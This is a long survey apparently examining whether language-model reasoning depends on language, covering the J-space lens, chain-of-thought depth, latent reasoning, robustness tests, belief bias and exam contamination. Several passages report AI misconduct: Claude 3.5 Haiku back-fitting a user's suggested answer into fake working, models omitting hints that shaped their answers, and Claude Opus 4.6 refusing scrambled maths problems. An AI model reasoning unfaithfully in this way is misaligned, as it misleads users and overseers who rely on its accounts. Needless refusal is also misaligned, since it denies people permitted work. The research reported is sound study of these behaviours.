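The terms "automatic" and "flexible" explain less than they seem to. Gurnee and colleagues can't predict in advance which tasks need the J-space, and they suggest that an automatic task could be defined as one the model can still do after the J-space is removed. Under that definition, "automatic" describes the results without explaining them. Many of the tasks the model could still do also let it choose an answer or copy one from a passage, while many of those it did worse on required it to produce one. That difference might explain why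 performance held up on multiple-choice questions but not on trivia questions. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, overstates the result when it says that Claude lost its "higher-order cognitive functions".

### The comparison with the human mind

The phrase "global workspace" comes from a theory of human consciousness that Bernard Baars proposed and Dehaene, Naccache and others developed. In this theory, most of the brain's work happens in specialised systems, outside awareness. A little information enters a shared workspace, where many systems can use it, and people can then talk about it and reason with it. The theory fits the J-space well in some respects, since a single change to "France" affects questions about capitals, languages and continents.

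Dehaene and Naccache regard the J-space as a landmark in research on consciousness, but they also describe large differences from the brain. Activity in the brain's workspace sustains itself through loops between regions, while information in a language model passes through the layers once for each token. The capacities may differ too. The lens finds about 25 active tokens at a time, but many of them relate to the same thing, and further tests suggested about six distinct ideas. People can usually hold three or four items in working memory. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has any experiences.

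A thought that someone could put into words need not consist of words. The human theory treats the ability to report a thought as a sign that it has entered the workspace. People can report a mental picture or a planned movement, though neither is a sentence. The J-space likewise contains what the model could talk about, so a list of tokens from it is weaker evidence that the model thinks in words than it seems.

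### How reliable is the lens?

Other researchers have reproduced some of the results on models that anyone can download. *J-Space* (2026), an independent explanation of the technique, applied it to Google's Gemma 3 4B with a similar prompt about the animal that spins webs. "Spiders" ranked first in layers 22 to 24 of 34, and words such as "legs" and "claws" followed. The logit lens, an older technique that treats each layer's vector as if it were the final one, did not show "spider" clearly until after layer 26. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of language models, also replicated some of the findings for a collection of commentaries that Anthropic published with the research.

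Nanda's replication used Qwen 3.6 27B, whose vocabulary includes many Chinese phrases as single tokens. After ambiguous sentences, the lens sometimes showed a token meaning "what does it mean?". An English vocabulary has no single token for that phrase, so in many other models the lens would miss the same concept or break it into fragments. The lens's output therefore depends partly on which words and phrases have their own token.

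*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the logit lens predicted the model's next token better than the Jacobian lens in all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and in 22 of 23 layers in GPT-2 medium. This is weak evidence against Gurnee and colleagues, because the models were tiny by current standards and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. Predicting the next token is also not the main purpose of the Jacobian lens, although it did worse at predicting later tokens too. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every model has a J-space that the lens can read.

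### Why written steps help

A model with $L$ layers has $L$ rounds of processing in which to produce its next token, however hard the problem is. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can read that result back in at the first layer and process it again. After writing $T$ tokens, the longest chain of rounds in which each depends on the one before is

$$L \times (T + 1)$$

An 80-layer model that answers immediately does 80 rounds of computation, one per layer. If it first writes 500 tokens of working, it does 80 × 501 rounds, or just over 40,000.

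Some problems seem to require written steps. Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and a model reads a list of a thousand swaps and has to say where the ball ends up. If the model writes out its steps, it can note the ball's position after each swap, using only the previous note and the next swap. Without written steps, it must combine all thousand swaps in a fixed number of layers.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a model with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can, in a single pass, solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which a circuit of fixed depth can solve by doing many operations in parallel. Most theorists believe that the cup problem is outside this class when the list can be any length. Merrill and Sabharwal later found that writing out very few steps adds little to what a model can solve, but that a number of steps proportional to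 the length of the problem is enough for tasks like following the cups. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the length, such models can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, which computer scientists usually treat as the practical ones.

These theorems concern what a model could do with suitable weights, and don't guarantee that training will find those weights. They also apply to problems of unlimited length, so a deep enough model might handle a short list of swaps without writing out steps. But they give a reason for writing steps that doesn't depend on English. The written tokens act as a memory, and a note like "ball: 3" would work as well as a full sentence.

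The ablation results support the same conclusion. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed Sonnet 4.5's J-space on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, its performance suffered much less if it could write out the steps than if it had to answer immediately. The researchers think the model was writing down what it would otherwise have had to keep in the J-space. This is plausible, because writing out the steps also turns one hard question into a series of easier ones, and the model could still do many easy tasks without its J-space.

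Each token a language model writes carries little information. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, whereas the vector that produced it contains thousands of numbers. Later tokens can still use earlier internal vectors through the attention mechanism, but each layer can use only results from the layers below it. An ordinary language model can send a result from its last layer back to its first only by writing it as a token.

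### Do the steps have to mean anything?

If written tokens help only by letting a model compute more before it answers, meaningless ones might work too. Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman tested this in 2024 with rows of dots. They trained small models to decide whether any three items in a list added up to zero, counting only the last digit of each sum. A list of 12 items has 220 possible groups of three. Models that produced dots before answering learned to do this for long lists, which models that answered immediately could not.

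The dots cannot pass on a result, because a dot is the same whatever the model has worked out. They add no depth, so the formula for written steps doesn't apply to them. But each dot gives the model another set of vectors, so the model can check different groups at different dots. Dots should therefore help with problems that divide into many independent checks, but not with a long series of swaps, where each step depends on the last.

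To teach the models this, Pfau and colleagues also had to include examples with written steps that the model could carry out in parallel, because dots alone weren't enough. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic found that replacing a chain of thought with filler didn't help the model they tested. But in late 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that several newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5, did somewhat better at mathematics without written reasoning if they had filler, such as the numbers from 1 to 300, before the answer. So recent models can make some use of tokens that contain no working, but such tokens don't replace a chain of thought.

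In 2025, Kambhampati's research group trained small models from scratch to solve mazes by first writing out the steps of a search. When the group replaced the steps in the training examples with steps from unrelated mazes, the models still performed about as well, and sometimes better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. Learning to write steps can therefore help for reasons other than what the steps mean. But these models are very different from one that writes a proof, where a wrong line usually affects the lines after it.

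### Reasoning in vectors

A model could avoid the limits of tokens by feeding its vectors back in directly. Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta and the University of California, San Diego, built such a system in 2024 and called it Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". It normally works like any language model, but in its reasoning mode it uses the final vector for one position as the input for the next, without choosing a token in between. After a fixed number of these steps, it returns to text and writes the answer.

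The researchers trained GPT-2 in this way and compared it with versions that wrote out their steps and versions that answered immediately. They tested the models on GSM8K and on their own test, ProsQA, in which the model must find a route through a network of statements such as "every A is a B".

| Method | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Written steps | 42.9% | 77.5% |
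| Steps in vectors | 34.1% | 97.0% |

Vectors did best on ProsQA, probably because many of its statements don't lead to the answer. A vector can represent several routes at once, so the model can look further ahead before choosing, whereas a written step commits it to one route. On GSM8K, written steps were still better, but vectors scored twice as high as immediate answers. Reasoning by language models is not always a "language task" in the medium sense, because Coconut worked through several steps without putting any into words.

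Coconut's training still used written language. Hao and colleagues began with examples that had written steps, then gradually replaced the steps with vectors. Without this gradual replacement, the GSM8K score was 14.4%, no better than answering immediately. The model seems to have needed the words to learn, but not afterwards. Similarly, the men with aphasia could calculate after losing much of their language, but they had learned arithmetic before losing it.

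Later systems reduced the difference between reasoning in vectors and reasoning in words on arithmetic. CODI, from 2025, trained a single model to solve each problem both ways and to reach a similar internal state just before the answer. At the size of GPT-2, it did about as well on GSM8K with vectors as with written steps. The same year, Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained a model with 3.5 billion weights that passes its vectors through the same block of layers repeatedly before it writes each token. Its mathematics scores rose with the number of repetitions, and it did not need special training on worked solutions. These models were much smaller than the leading ones, which still write long chains of thought, so it is unclear how far vectors could replace words in research mathematics.

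### Do the written steps match the computation?

Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it added 36 and 59 after it had given the answer, so the explanation could not have contributed to the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can affect it, but may still misrepresent how the model reached it.

The Anthropic researchers who traced that sum found cases where the written steps matched the model's computation and cases where they did not. When Claude 3.5 Haiku needed the square root of 0.64, it worked out the square root of 64, as its written steps implied. In another problem, it had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, which it could not do directly. The user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, but the true value (in radians) is about 0.755. The trace showed that the model had divided the user's answer by 5 and presented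 the result as if it had calculated the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written steps changed to fit.

The written reasoning of a reasoning model can also omit what influenced its answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Training by reward does little to encourage fuller disclosure, since it usually rewards only the final answer.

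A chain of thought may leave out part of a model's reasoning and still contain steps that the model needs. Lanham and colleagues tested this by cutting chains of thought short or inserting mistakes, then checking whether the answer changed. The answer often changed on algebra word problems, so the model was relying on what it had written. It rarely changed on easy science questions, which suggests that the model could have answered them without the steps.

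This difference fits the theory of fixed depth. A model can answer an easy question within its layers, so its written steps may be no more than a plausible explanation. A long enough problem takes more steps than the layers can perform, so a text-only model has to write down intermediate results. In 2025, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that models had much more trouble hiding their reasoning when a task was hard enough to require a chain of thought. A long proof is such a task. The written steps can omit much of the model's reasoning, such as why it tried a particular approach, but the model probably could not have found the proof without writing anything down.

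## Does the wording of a problem change the answer?

If a model's mathematical ability consists of patterns learned from the way people write problems, its accuracy should vary with a problem's wording, familiarity and topic, even when the logic stays the same. The accuracy of a model that follows the logic should change little. Researchers test this by rewriting problems. The table shows typical changes to a problem adapted from *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024).

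| Change | Problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks double Friday's number. How many does he have? | 190 |
| New names | Amina picks 44 plums on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday she picks double Friday's number. How many does she have? | 190 |
| New numbers | Oliver picks 31 kiwis on Friday and 47 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks double Friday's number. How many does he have? | 140 |
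| Irrelevant detail | The original, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. | 190 |
| Unfamiliar rule | The original, with every number in base 9. | 212 |

In base 9 the columns are worth 1, 9 and 81 instead of 1, 10 and 100. So "44" means 4 × 9 + 4, or 40 in base 10, and the total of 173 is written as "212" (2 × 81 + 1 × 9 + 2).

These tests mainly concern the source sense of "language task", since they help show whether a model learned a general procedure from text or something narrower. They are weaker evidence about mechanism, because a model with separate parts for grammar and arithmetic would still fail if it misread the problem, and some rewritten problems are also harder to calculate.

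### New names and new numbers

Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They generated 50 versions of each question and tested 25 models. Changing the names affected accuracy less than changing the numbers. When both changed, accuracy fell from 87% to 79.1% for Gemma 2 9B and from 88% to 82.1% for Phi-3.5-mini, while GPT-4o stayed at about 95%. The researchers suggested that models imitate steps from their training data rather than reason logically.

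GSM-Symbolic also points to how much scores varied between sets of 100 questions that differed only in names and numbers. For Gemma 2 9B, the best and worst sets were more than 12 points apart. But chance alone would produce a spread like this. A model with a 79% chance of getting each question right would have a standard deviation of about 4 points between sets, and Gemma's was only 3. The variation therefore adds little to what the average already shows, which is that the model makes mistakes.

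The average drop is also less certain than it first appeared. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the same models with a statistical method that accounts for differences in question difficulty. Only eight models showed a significant change. The new versions of the questions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and after the researchers accounted for this, the change remained significant in only four of the eight. Large numbers stopped making a difference when the researchers asked the models to write a short program and ran it to get the answer. Some of the original drop therefore came from trouble with arithmetic rather than with understanding the question.

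Długosz and colleagues found only two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, for which no explanation was better than reliance on learned patterns. But their analysis used only 100 original questions, so it could easily miss a real drop of a few points. It also covered only open models with fewer than 30 billion weights.

### Irrelevant details

The statistical objections matter much less for the other main test by Mirzadeh and colleagues, because its effects were so large. They added a detail to math problems that looked relevant but should not change the answer. One problem asked for a total number of kiwis and mentioned that five of them were small. Both Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted those five and answered 185 instead of 190.

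| Model | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Showing a model eight solved versions of the same question without the distracting detail usually did not help it answer the version with the detail. Models seem to use the detail out of a habit learned from school problems, where nearly every number has a use.

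However, some of the questions were ambiguous, unlike the one about the small kiwis. In one, the task was to find how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The donation was not meant to affect the answer, but a person might reasonably assume that it matters and work out the difference for what is left. That mistake is about what the writer meant, which is a matter of language, and the calculation may still be correct.

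Later models handle irrelevant material better. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) rewrote 100 questions in several ways, each at up to five levels of severity. The table gives accuracy, weighted toward the most heavily altered questions.

| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 94.3% | 89.3% |
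| Paraphrase | 96.5% | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| Misspellings and other noise | 98.9% | 93.5% | 85.3% |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6% | 94.7% | 68.3% |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1% | 74.0% | 69.2% |

For o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, paraphrases and irrelevant sentences made almost no difference. The earlier test differed because Mirzadeh and colleagues chose irrelevant details that seemed to call for a calculation. Conflicting instructions, such as a fake order from an administrator, lowered performance more, but they test which instructions a model follows more than how it reasons.

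Golsefid also made some questions unanswerable. The models usually detected when essential information was missing. But when a question rested on an impossible premise, these three models detected the problem only 7–8% of the time and otherwise tended to calculate a number. They may again have been turning every sentence into arithmetic. However, the instructions also asked for a final numerical answer, which would have made that response more likely.

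Irrelevant details can still distract smaller reasoning models. *DAGGER* (2026) added such details to word problems in Bangla. Models trained for reasoning lost 14 to 20 points and used about five times as many tokens as standard models. One standard model, Qwen 2.5 3B, fell from 53.7% to 13.0% on one set of problems. The most errors came from facts about a related person or thing, such as the number of kiwis Oliver's sister has in a problem about Oliver's kiwis.

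### Scrambled text

In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) went much further than paraphrase. They distorted the text of problems from the AIME, an American high-school maths competition, in 13 ways, for example by reversing every word or mixing two problems together letter by letter. They told the models how to undo any distortion that needed decoding.

Scrambling the text of the problems lowered accuracy by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 47% for the open model Qwen3-30B and 53% for Nemotron-7B. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell by 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attack.

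The researchers conclude that the open models' reasoning is too closely fitted to ordinary text, but a simpler explanation is that these models could not decipher the problems. On 2024 AIME problems whose lines ran alternately left to right and right to left, Gemini scored 99% and Qwen3 16%. When the text ran up and down in columns instead, Gemini scored 65% and Qwen3 about 1%. The mathematics was identical, so the difference between the two layouts must come from deciphering them. Scrambling also breaks familiar words into unfamiliar tokens, and the researchers counted an answer as wrong if the model reached its output limit, which is more likely when it must first unscramble the text.

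All the models coped fairly well when the researchers only added or replaced words, for example by inserting "not not" before a number. The open models did worse when the researchers reversed the order of sentences, words or letters, which the models had to undo before starting the mathematics. But they also did worse on an ordinary problem if they had to solve several unrelated ones first in the same answer. Surrounding text can therefore affect their reasoning even when they have no trouble reading the problem.

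### Unfamiliar rules

A model unaffected by changes of wording might still depend on having seen a type of problem often. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested this with 11 "counterfactual" tasks, which keep the general method but change a familiar rule. One was two-digit addition in different bases. To check that the models understood each base, they asked for the number after a given one, and GPT-4 got 90% of these questions right in base 9.

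| Base | GPT-4, writing its steps | After 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 38.6% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 56.5% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 74.0% | 88.7% |

Without examples, GPT-4 did better at addition in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10 but rare. Familiarity therefore mattered more than similarity to base 10. With sixteen examples, though, the model must have been able to apply a method of carrying to new numbers, because the examples can't contain the answers to a thousand test sums. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist.

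GPT-4 also did worse at grammar when the rules were unfamiliar. When it had to find the main subject and verb of an English sentence without writing out steps, it scored 88% with normal word order and between 63% and 68% with other orders. If such drops showed that an ability was not real, we would have to doubt GPT-4's command of English grammar as well as its arithmetic.

A model can also fail an unfamiliar task because of one difficult step. In one such task, a model continues a pattern of letters using a shuffled alphabet, so it must track each letter's new position. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) attributes models' failures on this task to trouble with counting positions, not to an inability to see the analogy.

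Tests from late 2025 found that familiar rules and meanings still interfere with models' reasoning. *MatheMagic* (2025) gave models examples of altered arithmetic and counted how often they answered by the normal rules instead. Larger models such as Qwen 32B sometimes did this, and weaker ones did it more often. *Semantic Deception* (2025) attached misleading meanings to the symbols in simple additions. OpenAI's reasoning model, o1, did much better than its ordinary model, GPT-4o, but DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, did worse than its ordinary model, V3. R1 sometimes replied to the symbols as if they were a sentence instead of doing the sum, and on the hardest version it was right less than half the time. Neither study covers the leading models of 2026.

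### Probable and improbable answers

Next-word prediction might also make a model favour answers that resemble ordinary text. R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues tested this with simple ciphers, such as one that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "hello" becomes "uryyb". The decoding method is the same for every message, yet GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and only 13% when it was an improbable one.

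A formula from probability theory helps to explain this. If $x$ is the coded message and $y$ a possible answer, then

$$P(y \mid x) \propto P(x \mid y)\,P(y)$$

Here $P(y)$ is how common the answer is in ordinary text, and $P(x \mid y)$ is how well it fits the code. A perfect decoder can ignore $P(y)$, because only one answer fits. But suppose a model's decoding favours the right sentence by 9 to 1, and a wrong sentence is 20 times as common as the right one. Then the odds are 20 to 9 in favour of the wrong one. If better decoding favours the right sentence by 1,000 to 1, the odds become 50 to 1 in its favour. So the effect of $P(y)$ on the answer should shrink as decoding improves, even if the model still prefers common text.

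The follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), also found the effect in o1. On ciphers and three other tasks, including reversing a list and translating into Pig Latin, o1 was more accurate when the answer was probable. It also wrote more tokens when the answer was improbable, which suggests that those cases were harder for it. GPT-5.4's success on scrambled AIME problems shows that deciphering has since improved, but not that the effect is gone, because the unscrambled text is an ordinary competition problem and therefore probable.

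### Belief bias

People are also influenced by what an argument is about. Compare these two:

- All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore, roses are flowers.
- All insects need oxygen. Mice need oxygen. Therefore, mice are insects.

Both have the same form and both are invalid, but the first is easier to accept because its conclusion is true. Psychologists call this belief bias. In a 1983 study, Jonathan Evans and colleagues asked people to judge arguments of this general kind, known as syllogisms, and recorded how often they accepted the conclusion:

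| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid | 71% | 10% |

Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models show the same bias. According to *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025), they found it both in syllogisms and in the Wason selection task, in which a person chooses which cards to turn over to check a rule. Wu and colleagues had similarly found that GPT-4's accuracy on logic problems fell from 98.8% to 82.7% when they rewrote the premises to contradict common sense.

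The bias toward intuitive answers has almost disappeared in some newer models. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) compared syllogisms where logic and intuition agree with ones where they conflict. Twelve of 14 models did better when logic and intuition agreed. The average gap across all 14 was 10.8 points, but the gap varied greatly between models.

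| Model | Logic and intuition agree | Logic and intuition conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0% | 98.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.2% | 98.4% |

Size does not explain the differences, since GPT-OSS-20B is much smaller than Llama 3.3 70B. Training for reasoning does not guarantee an improvement either, because the Qwen model is a reasoning model.

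An international competition in 2026, SemEval Task 11, set out to reduce the bias. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes its 960 syllogisms, balanced between valid and invalid and between believable and unbelievable. The score penalised the content effect (CE), a measure of how far believability changes a system's judgements:

$$\text{Score} = \frac{\text{Accuracy}}{1 + \ln(1 + \text{CE})}$$

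If accuracy and the content effect are both in percentage points, a system with 95% accuracy scores 95 with no content effect, but only 34 with a content effect of 5. The system in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) uses a language model to translate each syllogism into logical notation, and a theorem-proving program then decides whether the syllogism is valid. The program receives only symbols, so the believability of a conclusion can't affect its decision, though it could still distort the language model's translation.

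*UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* also cites research that traced the circuits models use for syllogisms. The models had learned ways of reasoning that do not depend on content, but these were entangled with knowledge of the world. That would explain why a model can often follow the logic but still go wrong when the conclusion is unbelievable.

When a model makes an error that people also make, the error alone doesn't show that the model isn't reasoning, since people who make it can reason. It also doesn't show that reasoning is a language skill. People show belief bias even though brain scans suggest that they reason mostly outside the language network, and the bias depends on what they know about roses and mice rather than on grammar. But a shared error doesn't prove that models reason as people do. A model may have learned the bias by imitating flawed arguments in its training text,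 while people may rely on belief to save effort.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), another critical study by several of the *GSM-Symbolic* researchers, changed a puzzle's size and kept its rules the same. A system that follows a general method should be able to apply it to larger puzzles.

One of their four puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. To move $n$ discs, the player moves the top $n-1$ to the spare peg, moves the largest, and then moves the $n-1$ discs on top of it. The minimum number of moves $T(n)$ is therefore

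$$T(n) = 2T(n-1) + 1 = 2^n - 1$$

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes at least 7 moves with three discs and 1,023 with ten. The study compared reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, with similar models that did not write long chains of thought. The ordinary models did better on easy puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both failed completely on hard ones, however much computation they used. The reasoning models also started writing fewer tokens as the puzzles neared the difficulty at which they failed.

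A model's accuracy can collapse suddenly as puzzles get larger even if the model still has the right method. If it gets each move right 99.9% of the time, it will solve a seven-disc puzzle in 88% of attempts, a ten-disc puzzle in 36%, and a 13-disc puzzle almost never. Few people could write out the 1,023 moves of the ten-disc puzzle without a mistake either. Occasional mistakes do not explain why the models wrote less on harder puzzles, which looks more like giving up.

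Critics soon found problems with the test. Alex Lawsen argued that models were running out of space to list every move, and that they could write a short program that solved the 15-disc puzzle. Writing the program shows that a model can state the method, but not that it can carry out thousands of steps itself. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that some versions of another puzzle, River Crossing, had no solution. In that puzzle, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat without breaking a rule about who may be left together, which is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat for three.

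There is some evidence against the objection that models ran out of space. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the Tower of Hanoi test with a limit of 30,000 tokens. No model's answer was cut off, and the paper concludes that the limit was not the main cause of failure. But a model that stops early because the full answer would be very long would never reach the limit.

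The criticism of River Crossing invalidates the results for the unsolvable versions, but the Tower of Hanoi results still show that these early reasoning models were unreliable over long sequences of exact steps. That is a real weakness, but poor evidence that their reasoning was an illusion. It also has little to do with language, since each extra disc makes the solution longer without making the problem harder to read.

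### The same problem in different languages

Translating a problem changes nearly all of its words but not its mathematics. In 2022, Freda Shi and colleagues had 250 GSM8K problems translated into ten languages. Google's PaLM did better in English than in most of the other languages, but it solved more than 40% of the problems in every language, including Bengali and Swahili, which made up a tiny share of its training text. In 2024, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 91.6% on the same test. So the gaps between languages have narrowed considerably, at least for grade-school problems.

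De Varda and colleagues found much larger gaps between languages when they gave models sums written in number words. The models, which had no training beyond pretraining, did far better in English than in Italian. They had to turn the words into quantities and calculate, whereas translated word problems usually keep their digits.

A model may do worse at mathematics in one language than in another because it misreads the language, because it learned to calculate separately in each language, or because it reasons less well when it writes its steps in that language. Changing one part of the task at a time can help researchers separate these causes. If a model fails a problem in Swahili but solves it after translating it into English, it could already do the mathematics but had trouble using Swahili. If it fails only when it must write its steps in Swahili, the problem is the language of the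 steps. Number words may also be harder in some languages than in others. The French for 97, for example, literally means "four twenties ten seven".

If a model scored equally well in every language, that would be good evidence that its mathematics does not depend on the words of any particular language. But it might still have needed language to learn mathematics, because a model may learn a method from English text and then use it in Swahili.

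## What do exam scores and new proofs show about general reasoning?

In March 2023 OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT-4, had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. People in most of the United States must pass a bar exam before they can practise law, so many readers took the result as a sign that the model could reason like a lawyer, and perhaps reason in general. That conclusion depends on a chain of four claims:

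1. The score is accurate.
2. The model earned it with the skill the exam is meant to test.
3. The skill also works outside the exam.
4. The skill belongs to a general ability to reason.

Each claim can be false even if all the earlier ones are true. Someone who is 80% sure of the first claim, and 80% sure of each later claim if the earlier ones are true, should therefore be only 41% sure that all four are true (0.8⁴).

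### Why a test can work for people and fail for models

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is taken to measure. The arithmetic tests given to Clever Hans, a German horse of the early 1900s, lacked it. Hans answered sums by tapping a hoof, and he was usually right. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that Hans failed when he could not see anyone who knew the answer. Questioners moved very slightly when the taps reached the right number, and Hans stopped when he saw the movement, so his scores measured how well he watched people.

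The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who draws on studies of animals and babies, told Quanta Magazine that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition and could adapt the ones psychologists use in those studies. Pfungst changed the conditions to see whether the success continued, and researchers do the same when they reword a problem.

Exams for people rely on correlations between abilities. If an exam score and another ability have a correlation of $r$, the best simple prediction of the other ability is

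$$\hat{y} = r\,x$$

where $x$ is the exam score and $\hat{y}$ is the predicted ability, both measured in standard deviations from the average. With a correlation of 0.5, someone two standard deviations above average on the exam should be about one above average on the other ability. But $r$ comes from data about people. A person who can multiply ten-digit numbers in their head is probably good at algebra too, while a pocket calculator multiplies better than any of us and can't do algebra at all.

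The abilities of language models are also correlated. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks and found that three factors explained much of the variation: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. A high score on one reasoning task was therefore some evidence of high scores on others. Reasoning and core language modelling were separate factors, which is weak evidence against treating them as one ability. However, researchers can't tell from differences between models' scores which parts of a model are responsible for each.

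### GPT-4 and the bar exam

OpenAI gave no source for GPT-4's bar exam percentile, and the organisation that writes the exam does not publish percentiles. In *Re-Evaluating GPT-4’s Bar Exam Performance*, Eric Martínez found that the figure matched a chart from the February 2019 exam in Illinois. Most people who sit the exam in February are retaking it after failing in July, and they score much lower than first-time takers. He therefore compared GPT-4's reported score with the scores of other groups.

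| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers, Illinois | about 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July takers, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

For the last two rows he had to estimate how scores were distributed. First-time takers average 143.8 on each half of the exam, or 287.6 in total, and GPT-4's reported total was 298. He assumed a normal distribution and worked out its standard deviation from the pass mark and pass rate in New York. A score's distance from the average, in standard deviations, is

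$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $x$ is the score, $\mu$ the average and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. A standard deviation of about 34 reproduces his result: GPT-4's score is then 0.31 standard deviations above the average, higher than 62% of first-time takers. About 30% of first-time takers would fall below 270, the most common pass mark. Among those who passed, the share below GPT-4 is therefore about (0.62 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30), or 46%. Martínez gives this figure as the 48th percentile in his abstract and the 45th in his results, and the calculation favours the lower one.

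Martínez reproduced GPT-4's multiple-choice result on the bar exam, but he found several problems with how the essays had been graded. GPT-4 had also done poorly on other exams that involve writing. On a school exam in English literature, it scored between the 8th and 22nd percentiles, no higher than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. The essays were GPT-4's worst part of the bar exam, though one would expect them to be its best if fluent prose explained the result.

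The third claim was weaker still. The exam covers general legal principles rather than the law of any particular state, and legal practice does not consist of answering multiple-choice questions. People also sit the exam without books, whereas GPT-4 had trained on an enormous amount of text and was in effect taking an open-book exam. The result was still not trivial, since GPT-3.5 had scored around the 2nd percentile among first-time takers, but a model can improve that much at an exam without becoming a competent lawyer.

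### Contamination

A model might also pass an exam because its training data contained the test questions or close copies of them, a problem called contamination. In AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a case from Codeforces, a website for programming contests. Horace He had found that GPT-4, whose training data ended in September 2021, solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 and none out of ten recent ones.

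If GPT-4 had been equally likely to solve old and new problems, the chance that its ten successes would all be among the old ones would have been about 1 in 185,000. The newer problems could have been harder, but Narayanan and Kapoor then found that GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems from before 5 September 2021 and none from after 12 September, which a gradual rise in difficulty would not explain. When they gave it only the title of a problem, GPT-4 also produced a link to the contest the problem came from.

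Few exams have such clear dates, so developers usually search the training data for test questions. OpenAI stripped out spaces and symbols, picked three random strings of 50 characters from each question, and looked for exact matches. This search could easily miss a question reprinted with new names and numbers. Comparing texts by meaning would catch more copies, but someone would have to decide how similar two texts must be to count as copies.

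Writing a new test avoids that decision. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote new grade-school word problems to match GSM8K. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new set, and the drop tended to be larger for models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K questions word for word. The leading models showed little or no drop. Contamination therefore inflated some scores but did not account for most of what the models could do. In 2025 the MathArena project, which tests models on competitions as soon as they take place, reported strong signs of contamination in the 2024 AIME. DeepSeek used that test to evaluate R1-Zero, so R1-Zero's reported scores may be somewhat too high.

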